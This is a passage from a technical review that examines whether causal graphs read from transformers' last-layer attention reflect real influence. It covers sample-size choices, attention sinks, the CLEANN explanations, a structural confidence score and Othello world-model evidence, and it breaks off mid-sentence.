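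The partial correlation is g / sqrt(1 + g^2). It has the same sign as the direct effect and is zero only when the direct effect is zero. In the three-token text, G(3, 1) = 0.1 and G(2, 1) = 0.5, so g is 0.1 / sqrt(1.25) = 0.0894 and the partial correlation is 0.089, as before. With N = 64, this test would keep the edge from token 1 to token 3 only if the direct effect were larger than about 0.38 in absolute value.

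A simpler method would be to calculate G and delete every entry below some size. Partial correlations have the advantage that they don't depend on the units of the variables. Direct effects can be enormous when a position gives itself little attention, so a fixed cutoff on G would treat such positions very differently from others. One could instead apply the cutoff to these partial correlations directly, without searching through smaller sets. That would have kept the direct effect of -0.9 in the earlier example, which the search deleted because it began with nothing fixed.

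The search is more useful if there may be hidden common causes, because a PAG can mark them with a ↔ edge, or use a circle where an edge's endpoint is undetermined, while G cannot represent them. However, the search requires LL^T to be the correct covariance matrix, including any dependence the hidden causes create.

### The sample size

The Fisher z-test needs a sample size, which a covariance matrix doesn't contain. For example, a function in GeneNetwork's code repository takes the matrix and the sample size as separate inputs. Tetrad normally uses the number of samples in the data but lets the user enter a different "effective" number.

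The 2023 paper, the 2025 paper and the Causality Lab README don't state what N is for an attention matrix. Intel Labs' example in the README builds the partial-correlation test, with a threshold of 0.01, from a dataset, which has a definite number of records. An attention matrix has no such number, but the software must use some value of N to calculate a p-value.

The choice can change the whole graph. For the three-token text, the results are:

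| N | smallest correlation that keeps an edge with nothing fixed | edges in the final graph |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.46 | 2–3 |
| 64 | 0.32 | 1–2, 2–3 |
| 1,000 | 0.08 | 1–2, 2–3, 1–3 |

The edge between tokens 1 and 3 appears once N reaches about 840.

One candidate for N is the width of the head, which is 64 in the Othello model, because each column of V can be treated as one draw of the noise terms. But the method calculates LL^T from the attention weights, not from the columns of V.

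Another candidate for N is the number of tokens, which is also the number of rows in the matrix, but tokens are the variables here, not repeated observations of them. The formula would also fail for large conditioning sets. With 20 tokens and 18 of them in the conditioning set S, N - |S| - 3 is -1, which has no real square root.

The theory suggests that N should be infinite. If the noise terms have the identity matrix as their covariance, LL^T is the exact covariance of the variables, with no sampling error. Every nonzero partial correlation would then be significant, and the algorithm would keep almost every edge. In the four-move Othello matrix, all three missing edges have already returned by N = 700, so every move is connected to every other. Increasing N therefore removes the sparsity that the tests were supposed to provide, whereas a larger sample ordinarily brings a constraint-based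 algorithm closer to the true graph.

The significance level of 0.01 also loses its usual meaning. It normally means that about 1% of tests on independent variables will find an association because of random variation between samples. But a trained model given the same text twice computes the same attention matrix, up to rounding, so the p-value only converts a partial correlation into a number between 0 and 1. N and the significance level together set how strong an association must be to count as an edge, so a reader can't work out that threshold unless N is stated.

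## Whether last-layer attention measures influence inside the model

Yehezkel Rohekar and colleagues take the graph from the last layer because tokens affect one another only through attention. But every attention layer can move information between positions, so a model with 32 attention layers can do this 32 times. If the graph describes the model's computation rather than the process that wrote the text, L(i, j) should be large when token j strongly affects what the model computes at position i and small when it doesn't.

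### What Z = AV leaves out

A head's output is only one of the things that go into a prediction. Let y_i be the vector that enters the last layer at position i, and let W_O be the output projection, a learned matrix that turns a head's output back into a vector of the model's full width. Leaving aside normalisation, a layer with one head computes

h_i = y_i + A(i, 1) v_1 W_O + ... + A(i, i) v_i W_O

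and then adds F(h_i), where F is the feed-forward network. The prediction depends on h_i + F(h_i).

The term y_i is the residual connection, which carries each position's vector past the head unchanged, so a position influences itself far more than A(i, i) alone would indicate. Suppose for simplicity that v_j W_O equals y_j, so that the head copies vectors as they are. The position's own vector then has a coefficient of 1 + A(i, i). In the earlier example, where a position puts 0.9 of its attention on token 1 and 0.01 on itself, the total-effect reading gave token 1 an effect of 90. Including the residual connection reduces that effect to 0.9 / 1.01 ≈ 0.89.

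Attention weights also don't account for the length of the value vectors. If a position gives a weight of 0.9 to a token whose value vector has length 0.1, and a weight of 0.1 to a token whose value vector has length 5, the contributions have lengths 0.09 and 0.5, so the token with less attention contributes more. The output projection then affects the direction of each contribution. A contribution may raise the score of the word "wet", lower it or leave it unchanged, and the attention weight is positive in all three cases.

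Feed-forward networks process each position separately, but they still affect how much each token influences the output. For example, a neuron might output only the part of its input that exceeds 1. If tokens 1 and 2 each contribute 0.6, the neuron outputs 0.2, and removing either token reduces that to zero. The whole output depends on each token, which no pair of additive weights can express.

### Information that moved in an earlier layer

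The most serious omission is the mixing done by earlier layers. Take a model with two layers of one head each, no feed-forward networks, and vectors that are single numbers, which the heads copy unchanged. The three tokens start with values x1, x2 and x3. The relevant attention weights are:

| | token 1 | token 2 | token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **first layer, position 2** | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| **first layer, position 3** | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
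| **last layer, position 3** | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.95 |

After the first layer, the residual connection included, the three positions hold

2 x1, 0.1 x1 + 1.9 x2, and 0.8 x1 + 0.1 x2 + 1.1 x3.

The last layer adds its weighted average of these to the third one, which gives

1.58 x1 + 0.27 x2 + 2.15 x3.

Token 1 therefore has 0.74 times as much influence on the result as token 3 itself. But L(3, 1) is 0.01 / 0.95 = 0.011, about 70 times too small, because nearly all of token 1's influence was already at position 3 when the last layer began. Token 2 even has four times as much last-layer weight as token 1, although token 1 has almost six times as much influence.

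Trained models show the same pattern when they read words made of several tokens. *From Tokens to Words* (2024) measured how much attention the last token of such a word gives to the earlier ones. This attention was high in the first two or three layers and then fell by up to about 90%. The model has combined the tokens into a word well before the last layer.

Arithmetic is a more extreme case. Yan (2026), in *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3*, gave Llama-3-8B three-digit sums and set the output of every attention layer from a chosen layer onwards to zero. With layers 18 to 32 zeroed, the model still got at least 99.9% of the sums it had previously got right, but it got practically none once layer 17 was zeroed too. The last layer's attention weights can't explain answers that the model still produces without that layer's attention, though the experiment covered only one model and one task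 with a one-token answer.

In *Attend First, Consolidate Later*, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2024) asked a model for the capital of Italy and, partway through its layers, replaced the vector for "Italy" with one for "France" from another prompt. The model still answered "Rome" when the replacement was made in the top third of the layers, but answered "Paris" when it was made earlier. "Italy" therefore influences the answer, but its influence has reached the final position well before the last layer.

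### Removing late attention layers

Models used for ordinary question answering also lose little accuracy when some of their late attention layers are removed. In *Don't Go Breaking My LLM*, Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues (2026) removed attention layers from five models with 32 or 36 layers, starting with those that changed their input least, which were mostly late ones. Removing eight usually lowered accuracy by less than 0.06. On one set of science questions, Llama-3 8B's accuracy fell from 0.815 to 0.806 with eight attention layers removed, and to 0.564 with 16 removed.

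The way a model gets its answers can change without changing its accuracy. Tropeano and colleagues found that, even where accuracy was stable, the models' confidence often matched their accuracy less well and explanations of their answers often became less faithful.

The late attention layers that matter least don't necessarily include the last one. *Efficient Large Language Model Inference with Neural Block Linearization* (2025) lists the order in which a similar method drops attention layers. In Mistral-7B the last layer is dropped ninth with one set of calibration texts and sixteenth with another. In Llama-3.1-8B it is dropped seventeenth, after most of the layers in the upper half of the model. The last layer therefore seems to do more than its neighbours, which supports reading causal graphs from its attention, but most of the movement of information between tokens happens in earlier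 layers.

### Attention as explanation

Researchers debated whether attention weights explain predictions long before anyone read them as causal graphs. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) found that the weights often agreed poorly with gradients and with the effects of deleting words, and that very different weights, constructed separately for each input, could give almost the same prediction. *Attention is not not Explanation* (Wiegreffe and Pinter, 2019) replied that a trained model might not be able to produce such weights, and that whether attention explains a prediction depends on what one expects of an explanation. Both papers mainly studied recurrent networks, so they did not address mixing across many attention layers.

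In 2020, Kobayashi and colleagues proposed using the length of each weighted value vector instead of the attention weight alone. *C2DLM* (Han, Shan and colleagues, 2025) adopts a similar weighting to correct for attention sinks. This accounts for the vectors' length, but not for their direction or for earlier layers.

Attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema proposed in the same year, accounts for earlier layers and the residual connection by averaging each layer's attention matrix with the identity matrix and multiplying the results across layers. For the two-layer example, rollout gives position 3 weights of 0.40, 0.07 and 0.54 on the three tokens, which are in the same proportions as the true coefficients. The match is exact because the heads copy vectors unchanged and there are no feed-forward networks.

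### Deletion tests

Real models don't satisfy those conditions, and rollout does badly in them. Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, ranked the tokens of a prompt by importance in several ways and tested the rankings on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They replaced the top tokens' embeddings with zeros and recorded the probability that remained on the correct next token. Then they kept only the top tokens and recorded the probability again. A good ranking gives a low number in the first case and a high one in the second. The score is the difference, summarised over different numbers of tokens:

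| ranking | factual completion | reading comprehension | film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| random | 8.6 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| last-layer attention | 19.6 | 60.1 | 11.9 |
| mean attention | 19.2 | 72.4 | 11.5 |
| attention rollout | 2.5 | 28.9 | 7.1 |
| raw gradient | 10.8 | -3.3 | 0.1 |
| integrated gradients | 14.6 | 61.6 | 11.1 |
| layer-wise target propagation | 28.1 | 74.8 | 30.2 |

(Integrated gradients add up the gradient along a path from a blank input to the real one. Layer-wise target propagation, the paper's own method, traces the score of the correct token back through the whole network.)

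This is the best evidence for last-layer attention, which does far better than chance, beats rollout and raw gradients on all three tasks, and roughly matches integrated gradients. The result also holds for the final row of L, which ranks the tokens in the same order.

A last-layer attention weight can be high for an important token even if that token affects the output through earlier layers. For example, a model might attend to "Italy" again in the last layer after earlier layers have already produced "Rome". Deleting "Italy" from the prompt would change the answer, so the weight would score well in a deletion test even though the last layer's attention contributed nothing. The test also covers only the ranking of tokens for one prediction, while a causal graph needs the size of the effect for every pair of positions.

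*Contribution Weights* (2026) improves the ranking by combining attention weights with the relative lengths and directions of the vectors involved. In tests that deleted tokens from mathematics problems, this measure predicted the damage better than raw or value-weighted attention did at every deletion rate.

Individual heads also differ in how informative they are about influence. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) describes simple averages over heads as unreliable. It instead uses deletion experiments to learn how much to trust each head, and the resulting method performs as well as methods that need many deletions for every text. Attention weights evidently contain information about influence, but finding out which weights to use required measuring influence. The total-effect reading treats all last-layer heads equally.

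In the time-series transformers of Wang and colleagues, attention revealed little of the learned structure in deep models but much more in single-layer models, which have no earlier layers to mix information across positions.

### Attention sinks

Softmax weights must sum to 1, so a head with nothing useful to add must still attend to some token. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) argues that models use the first token for this purpose, to avoid mixing the other tokens too much. This works if the first token's value vector is short. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) points out that a head's output can't be longer than the weighted sum of the lengths of the value vectors, so a head that attends mainly to tokens with short value vectors leaves the residual vector almost unchanged.

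*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo et al., 2025) traces sinks to extremely large numbers in the first token's vector. In LLaMA3 8B, removing the first feed-forward network's contribution to that token prevented the large numbers from appearing and reduced the share of heads with a sink from at least 85% in the affected layers to zero.

It is less clear how much the sink depends on the special marker that many models place at the start of a text. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* reports that a model trained with the marker always in first place loses its sink when the marker is missing. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026) reports that a sink formed at the first position within two layers even without the marker. It links this to the high variance of the attention output at that position, which has no earlier tokens to average over.

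To see what a sink does to the graph, let every later position put a weight s on token 1 and the rest on itself. The correlations that LL^T gives are:

| s | token 1 and a later token | two later tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.39 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

With N = 64, the test treats every pair of tokens as dependent once s exceeds about 0.41, and the search ends with the star described earlier. Since token 1 separates each pair of later tokens, it can't be a collider between them, so it must cause at least one token in each pair. In the graph, token 1 therefore causes every later token, with at most one exception. This can't be right if token 1 is the start marker, because the causal mask makes the marker's vector the same in every text, so it can't explain why one text differs from another.

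In a longer text, with s = 0.9, the first ten rows of L are nearly identical apart from their diagonal entries. If the search tests tokens 1 and 10 with tokens 2 to 9 held fixed, the partial correlation is only 0.33 and the p-value is 0.012, so the search deletes that edge too. Token 10 then has no edges, even though its correlation with every other token is 0.99.

The objection from sinks is weaker for the last layer. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that sinks are strongest in the middle of a model. In roughly the last 15% of its depth, the first token no longer dwarfs the others, and many heads attend mostly to their own position or the one just before. However, a head that always attends to its own position gives an empty graph, and one that always attends to the previous position gives much the same graph for every text.

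Researchers also disagree about whether attention sinks affect the output. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) removed heads one at a time from three models and found that removing those with strong sinks had little effect in deeper layers. But in *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026), which studied models that also process sound and video, heads with similar sink scores had opposite effects on performance when removed. *BOS Summary* (2026) cites an analysis in which the sink carries global information that affects the output. A fixed start marker can't carry information about the text that follows, although a head can convey something by varying how much it attends to the marker. Either way, the size of the attention weight on the first token doesn't indicate how much that token matters.

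### The proponents' replies

In the method's defense, its arrows come from conditional independence tests rather than raw weights, and these tests can remove some distortions. Suppose that position 2 puts weights of 0.9 and 0.1 on tokens 1 and 2, and position 3 puts 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 on tokens 1, 2 and 3. The raw weight of 0.05 makes token 2 look unimportant to position 3. But the partial correlation between tokens 2 and 3 is 0.71 once token 1 is fixed, so the test keeps the edge between them.

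This reply works only for edges between later tokens when the first token is a sink. The tests calculate every correlation from A, so they can't recover anything that A leaves out. Setting W_O to zero in the last layer would stop that layer's attention from moving any information between tokens, but A and the graph would stay the same.

The other reply is that earlier layers count as context, which Rohekar and colleagues assign to the noise terms. On this view, the 0.8 x1 that reached position 3 in the first layer of the two-layer example is part of that position's noise, so L(3, 1) is rightly small.

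One can define the noise terms this way, but the graph then covers only what the last layer adds and no longer shows which tokens influenced a prediction. The noise terms are also still dependent, as in the earlier problem. If x1, x2 and x3 are independent with equal variance, the vectors entering the last layer at positions 1 and 3 have a correlation of 0.59.

### An intervention on one text

An experiment could settle the matter for a single text. The experimenter runs the model once and stores each last-layer head's matrix L and outputs, then replaces token j with another plausible token, leaves the rest of the text alone and runs the model again. If x_i stands for a head's output at position i divided by A(i, i), the total-effect reading predicts

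change in x_i = L(i, j) × change in x_j

for every later position i, with L taken from the original text. The experimenter should also record how much the next-token probabilities change at each position, because a head's output can change without affecting the prediction.

Replacing one token tests a whole column of L. A text of 60 tokens with ten alternatives for each would take 600 runs, which is little compute for a small model. Each token needs several alternatives because the effect depends on the replacement. Changing "Italy" to "France" changes the answer to a question about capitals, while changing it to "Italia" probably doesn't. L should also predict the changes better than distance in the text does, since nearby tokens tend both to matter more and to receive more attention.

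Keeping the text fixed is right if the nodes are the vectors inside the model, because the vectors between positions j and i can still change. If the nodes are the tokens, fixing the text blocks every path through the tokens in between, and the results should be compared with G. Testing L would then require letting the model regenerate everything after token j many times, because sampling is random.

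A second version would isolate the last layer by leaving the text unchanged and replacing only the vector that enters that layer at position j with the one from the altered text. This is close to what Ben-Artzy and Schwartz did with "Italy", but confined to one layer. If L predicted these changes but not those from replacing the token itself, the graph would describe the last layer's contribution and miss influence that arrived in earlier layers. The Othello and chess experiments of Yehezkel Rohekar and colleagues remove whole heads instead of changing single moves, so they can show that a head matters for the next move but not whether the arrows in its graph are correct.

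## Experiments with review classifiers, Othello and chess models

In 2023, the Intel researchers used their graphs to explain the predictions of models without a causal mask, by finding words or films whose removal changes the output. For GPT-style models, they tested whether a board-game model is more likely to pick a legal move when its attention matrices give what they call a confident graph.

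### Deleting words from film reviews

The 2023 method is called CLEANN, short for Causal Explanations from Attention in Neural Networks. It looks for a small set of input tokens whose removal changes the model's prediction. When BERT has classified a film review as negative, for example, CLEANN does the following:

1. Build the graph from the last-layer attention matrix, with one node standing for the prediction.
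2. List the tokens that have a path of possible influence to that node.
3. Delete one of the tokens directly connected to the prediction, run the model on the shortened review, and repeat for the others.
4. If no single deletion changes the prediction, try connected sets of two, then three and so on, and stop at the first set that works.

CLEANN returns only sets that change the prediction, which it confirms by running the model in step 3 or 4. The graph only determines which sets CLEANN tries and in what order.

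Rohekar and colleagues compared CLEANN with two searches that use attention weights directly. Pure-Attention builds up a set greedily, guided by the weights. Smart-Attention does the same but adds a token only if removing it narrows the gap between the original prediction's score and the runner-up's. The mean set sizes, from 25,000 reviews at each length, were:

| method | 20 tokens | 30 tokens | 40 tokens | 60 tokens |
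|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure-Attention | 5.52 | 8.88 | 12.71 | 13.14 |
| Smart-Attention | 3.62 | 4.63 | 6.03 | 6.41 |
| CLEANN | 2.82 | 3.48 | 3.58 | 3.53 |

The differences are large and statistically significant, and CLEANN's sets hardly grow with review length. Its results also vary less, with a standard deviation of 1.54 at 60 tokens, compared with 4.74 for Smart-Attention and 12.47 for Pure-Attention.

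Part of this advantage comes from the search rather than the graph. Suppose deleting one word would change the prediction, but that word has only the fifth-highest attention weight. A greedy search that adds words in order of weight returns five words. CLEANN tries every directly connected word by itself before it tries any pair, so it returns one. It would do this even if most of the graph were wrong, as long as this word had an edge to the prediction.

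A search without a graph could find sets at least as small by trying every possible set in order of size. For a review of 60 tokens, that means trying up to 60 single tokens, 1,770 pairs and 34,220 triples. The graph is useful if it helps the search find equally small sets with far fewer runs of the model. A good test would repeat the search using a random graph with the same number of edges, then compare the set sizes and the number of runs.

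The 2023 paper also argues that CLEANN's sets are more plausible. In one negative review, all three methods picked "bad". CLEANN also picked "but", while the baselines picked "pizza" or "cinema". Readers would probably agree that "but" matters more. However, if deleting "bad" and "pizza" also changes the prediction, that less plausible set describes the classifier's behaviour just as accurately.

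The recommender results are weaker. With BERT4Rec, the film recommender from the earlier CLEAR study, CLEANN's set was smaller than Pure-Attention's in about 25% of sessions, larger in about 10%, and the same size in the rest. After the films in the set were removed from the user's history, the model's new recommendation tended to rank higher in the original top five with CLEANN than with Pure-Attention. This suggests that CLEANN's sets affected mainly the first recommendation, but smaller sets might produce this result anyway, since removing fewer films changes the history less.

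### The games

For the GPT experiments, Yehezkel Rohekar and colleagues used two existing models trained on games between people. One is the Othello model that Li and colleagues trained on championship games. The other is a chess model from Toshniwal and colleagues' earlier study of whether language models can keep track of the board. The test sequences were random legal games, which don't resemble sensible play, so a model that had only learned to imitate good players might fail on them, while one that had learned the rules should still handle them.

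The researchers checked that the random games were unlike the training games by counting how often the last two to six moves of a sequence occurred in the training data. The frequencies clearly differed from those for human games held out of training. The researchers give the size of the Othello training set as about 132,000 games, which seems too high because Li and colleagues collected 7,605 games from one website and 132,921 from another, then kept a fifth of the total for validation. That leaves about 112,000 for training.

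On 1,000 random Othello games, the model's top choice was legal 95% of the time, but only 88% of the time after 15 moves. Rohekar and colleagues suggest that memorised patterns may be enough to pick a legal move near the start and end of a game, when there are fewer legal moves. They therefore concentrate on sequences of 10 to 30 moves, where accuracy is below average. If errors were independent, a model with 95% accuracy per move would get through 60 moves without an error only about 5% of the time.

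### The structural confidence score

The structural confidence score, R, is meant to measure how clearly an attention matrix separates dependent from independent pairs of tokens. The graph search produces a p-value for every conditional independence test. Those of 0.01 or more count as independent and the rest as dependent, and the score is

R = H_ind - H_dep,

where each H is the entropy of one group of p-values. The reasoning is that p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 when variables really are independent, which gives a high H_ind, and cluster near 0 when they are clearly dependent, which gives a low H_dep.

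The December 2024 workshop paper defines each H as the sum of -p log p over the p-values in its group. This sum isn't the entropy of a probability distribution, because the p-values don't add up to 1. With natural logarithms, a p-value of 0.37 adds the most (also 0.37), a p-value of 0.01 adds 0.05, and a p-value of 1 adds nothing.

The sum also grows with the number of tests. If the p-values above 0.01 were spread evenly, each would add 0.25 on average. The search stops testing a pair once it finds independence, so each missing edge contributes exactly one term to H_ind. R is therefore close to a weighted count of missing edges, minus a usually small correction for the tests that found dependence. A sequence of 15 moves has 105 pairs and one of 30 has 435, so scores for different lengths aren't comparable. The researchers compare only sequences of equal length, which removes this problem,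 but R still depends on how sparse the graph is.

More seriously, R can be low when the matrix fits a sparse graph perfectly. Sampling noise spreads p-values evenly under independence, but an attention matrix has no sampling noise. If two tokens are exactly independent given some others, their partial correlation is 0 and the p-value is 1, so the pair adds nothing to the score. For example, uniform attention over three tokens gives an exact chain, and its score is practically zero with N = 64, as in the earlier examples. A matrix in which every token depends strongly on every other also scores about zero, although in the theory a fully connected graph represents a complete lack of knowledge.

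The highest possible score for three tokens is 1.10, which requires all three pairs to have a p-value of 0.37. If each position in a head puts about a tenth of its attention on each earlier token and the rest on itself, the head scores close to this maximum and the resulting graph has no edges.

R can also change a lot for reasons unrelated to the game. Take a sequence of 15 moves in which every later position puts a share s of its attention on the first move and the rest on itself. Using only the tests with nothing fixed, and N = 64, the scores are:

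| s | R |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 12 |
| 0.2 | 28 |
| 0.3 | 30 |
| 0.4 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 0 |

All five matrices have the same simple pattern, and the only difference is the strength of the attention sink.

The 2025 paper still defines R as a difference of two entropies but gives no formula for them. Estimating each entropy from a histogram of the p-values would make it depend much less on the number of tests. Exact independences would still lower the score, because their p-values would all fall into the last bin.

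### Legal and illegal predictions

The main experiment compares the average R for sequences after which the Othello model picked a legal move with the average for those after which it picked an illegal one. Rohekar and colleagues repeated the comparison with different sets of tests, to see whether conditional tests add anything to the correlations that come directly from the attention matrix:

| tests included in R | lengths with a significant difference |
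|---|---|
| nothing fixed (raw attention) | 20 |
| exactly one token fixed | 17 |
| both of the above | 17, 20 |
| all tests used in the graph search | 15, 17, 20, 22 |

With all the tests, R was higher on average for legal predictions at every length, but the difference was not significant at 25 and 30 moves. The share of legal predictions also rose steadily with R in sequences of 15 or more moves. There was no clear trend at 10 moves, which the researchers attribute to memorisation.

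The link between R and legality is probably real, because four significant results out of six lengths would be very unlikely by chance if the tests were independent. They aren't fully independent if the shorter sequences are the openings of the same games. The first two rows of the table each have only one significant length, which is much weaker evidence, since six independent tests at the 5% level have roughly a one in four chance of producing at least one false positive.

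It is less certain that conditional tests improve on raw attention. A significant result for one version of R and a non-significant result for another don't establish that the two versions differ. That would require testing the difference directly. The samples of illegal predictions are also small. At 15 moves, an accuracy of 88% on 1,000 games leaves only about 120.

The difficulty of the position could explain the link without any causal graph. After 15 moves, 45 squares are empty. A random guess among them is right 27% of the time if 12 are legal, but only 9% if four are. The board also affects where the heads attend, so R could be higher in easy positions just because attention is different there. Comparing sequences with the same number of legal moves would help rule this out. It would also be useful to know whether R predicts errors better than the probability the model assigns to its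 top choice.

Other simple measurements of a model's internal state also carry information about legality. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, put illegal moves into Othello games and measured how far the model's vector at layer 5 moved from one turn to the next. A detector based on these distances, which needs no causal interpretation, scored an illegal move higher than a legal one 68% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This figure isn't directly comparable with R because they used a different Othello model and were detecting illegal moves in the input, not the model's own mistakes.

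The 2025 abstract overstates the evidence by saying that when the model generates illegal moves, "it also fails to capture a causal structure." The experiment found a difference between averages, and many individual sequences may not fit that pattern. Yehezkel Rohekar and colleagues also write in a summary for general readers that the models "could internalize the underlying game mechanics". Supporting that claim would require evidence that the graphs match the rules of the games.

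The researchers show examples of recovered graphs but don't score them against graphs derived from the rules. R can't replace such a score, because it depends only on the list of p-values. Reassigning the p-values to different pairs of moves would leave R unchanged, even if it made every arrow wrong.

Othello would make a proper comparison fairly easy. A legal move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. A program could replay each game and record which earlier moves placed or last flipped those discs. Arrows from these moves would give a graph of what made each move legal, and one could count how many of its arrows also appear in the attention graph.

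### Removing heads

The 2025 paper also includes head-pruning curves, which plot how well the model does as the researchers remove attention heads. This is the only game experiment in which they change the model instead of just observing it. If accuracy falls faster when they remove the heads with high R first, then R is related to how useful a head is.

But a head's usefulness could be related to R even if its graph meant nothing. A head in which every position attends mainly to the first move has a score near zero, as the example of the sink shows. Such heads often contribute little to the output, so removing them would do little harm. An additional test could remove heads in order of how much attention they give to the first move, or of the length of their output vectors. If those curves looked the same, the independence tests would have added nothing to these simpler measures.

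### Heads that follow one player's moves

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) gives a simpler description of what attention heads do in Othello models. It reports heads that attend only to one player's moves, switching between the odd and even positions in the sequence at each turn.

Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, sorted all the heads of an eight-layer Othello model into types. Heads that follow one player's moves make up most of the first six layers. In the last layer, the heads divide roughly equally into four groups:

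| type of head in the last layer | share |
|---|---|
| attends to the first move | 26% |
| attends to the last move or the one before it | 23% |
| attends to the moves of the player who has just moved | 26% |
| other | 24% |

About three quarters of the last layer's attention patterns thus depend largely on a move's place in the sequence. To see what this does to the graph, take a head that spreads its attention evenly over all the moves so far by the player who has just moved. For six moves, numbered 0 to 5, the rows for one player don't overlap with the rows for the other, so the search finds two separate chains:

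0 → 2 → 4 and 1 → 3 → 5.

According to this graph, Black's moves are independent of White's, although every move in Othello must trap at least one of the opponent's discs. The graph would also be the same whichever squares the players chose. Real heads don't spread attention so evenly. Hazineh and colleagues studied a model trained on random games, so the championship model's heads may differ. Comparing the graphs of many games at the same length would show how much they depend on the moves.

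The Othello model can apparently attend by position in the sequence, since the code by Li and colleagues builds on minGPT, a small open-source version of GPT that adds a learned vector for each position. The workshop paper says that training used no information about the board's layout or the rules, and gives as an example that "positional encoding was not used." This is correct if it refers to positions on the board, but apparently wrong if it refers to positions in the sequence. Li and colleagues say that they didn't tell the model how the squares are arranged, so that it had to learn, for instance, that C4 is below B4, but they don't say that they left out the order of the moves.

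### What the models know about the board

The best evidence that Othello models learn something about the game comes from probes, which are small classifiers that predict the state of each square from the model's internal vectors. Li and colleagues probed two models, one trained on championship games and the other on 20 million random games. At the best layer, a nonlinear probe got 1.7% of squares wrong for the random-game model and 9.4% for the championship model, compared with about 25% for an untrained network.

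Nanda and colleagues then showed that a linear probe is enough if it labels discs as belonging to the player to move or to the opponent, instead of as black or white. The probe reached 99.6% accuracy on the random-game model. They also changed the vectors to represent a different board, and the model's predictions changed to match. After they flipped a disc in this way, the list of predicted legal moves had an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 when they left the vectors alone.

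Some of a probe's accuracy doesn't require any knowledge of how discs flip. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares the published results with what can be predicted from a record of who played where and when. It concludes that the case for a board representation is strongest with the player-relative labels.

The workshop paper describes these studies as reading the board from attention matrices, but the probes use the vectors that pass between layers. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) cites earlier work suggesting that the model first updates its representation of the board and then uses it to find legal moves. The second step can take place in the feed-forward networks, where a graph based on attention would not show it.

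The last layer also seems a poor place to look for the rules. When Hazineh and colleagues edited the board representation one layer at a time, edits in the middle layers could change the model's next move, but edits in the last two layers had no effect. The random-game model may also use shortcuts late in the game. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about move 30, it often computed the correct legal moves before it had computed the whole board.

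Most of these results are for the model trained on random games, but the causal-graph experiments used the championship model, which appears to have learned the rules much less well. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven kinds of language model on both sets of games and found higher error rates on the championship games.

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, proposed a stricter test. If two sequences of moves lead to the same board with the same player to move, they allow the same continuations, so a model that has learned the rules should accept the same continuations after both. The model trained on random games did well on this test, but the model trained on championship games did badly, sometimes accepting a move after one sequence and rejecting it after another that led to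 the same board. When the researchers replaced even a small fraction of the championship model's moves with other legal ones, most of the games it produced were invalid.

This is hard to reconcile with the claim that the model has internalised the mechanics of Othello. It is consistent with the finding that R is higher before legal moves, though, since a model with patchy knowledge can still do better in some positions than in others.

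The 2025 paper passed peer review at ICML, but no independent group appears to have published a replication. Li and colleagues have released their models and Intel Labs has released its causal-discovery code, so repeating the Othello experiment should take little effort. Using the random-game model would be especially informative, because it has a much better representation of the board. But that model almost never makes illegal moves, so comparing R for legal and illegal predictions would be nearly impossible, and researchers would have to judge the graphs against the rules of the game.

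## Comparisons with known causal graphs

The Othello and chess experiments do not compare a recovered graph with the true one. Other researchers have trained or tested transformers on data from a known graph, so one can check whether attention matches direct effects, total effects or neither. None of them calculated the rescaled matrix L, but in some cases one can work out what it would look like from the attention patterns they found.

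### First-layer attention and direct parents

In *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent*, Nichani, Damian and Lee (2024) trained small transformers on sequences with a hidden causal graph over the positions. In their main task, each token has at most one parent and the graph is the same for every sequence. The transition rule, which sets the probability of each symbol given its parent's symbol, changes from one sequence to the next. The last token is random, and the model has to predict what would follow it under that sequence's rule.

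The model therefore has to infer the rule from the sequence. If the last token is B, the model can find earlier tokens whose parent was B and count how often each symbol appears among them. This takes two attention layers. The first copies each token's parent to the token's position, and in the second, the last position attends to tokens whose parent matches it. The trained models learned this method. The first layer's position scores converged to the graph's adjacency matrix, a table with a nonzero entry for each arrow and zeros elsewhere. Attention in that layer thus matched direct effects and gave almost no weight to grandparents, although they also have a total effect.

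Nichani and colleagues prove that gradient descent produces this pattern in a simplified model. At the start, each position spreads its attention evenly over itself and all earlier positions. The gradient then raises each earlier token's score by an amount that depends on the statistical dependence between that token and the current one. For the parent, this amount is the chi-squared mutual information, which measures how far the joint probabilities of two tokens depart from independence. By the data processing inequality, information cannot increase along a chain, so the parent's score rises the most. In the earlier text of Hs and Ts, where each letter repeats the one before it with 90% probability, the amounts are 0.64 for the parent, 0.51 for the grandparent and 0.41 for the token before that.

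Because of the softmax, a position's score rises only if its training signal is above the current weighted average, and it rises faster if the position already has a lot of weight. The parent's small lead therefore grows until the parent has nearly all the attention. Tokens without a parent get no consistent signal and keep attending evenly. The proof assumes that the two layers are trained one after the other and that most of the parameters are fixed at zero, but a less restricted two-layer model learned the same pattern in experiments.

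A head like this displays the true graph almost perfectly, yet the total-effect reading would get the graph wrong. Take the chain 1 → 2 → 3, and let positions 2 and 3 each put 0.99 of their attention on their parent and 0.01 on themselves. L(2, 1) and L(3, 2) are then 99 and L(3, 1) is 0, so the direct effect of token 1 on token 3 comes out as

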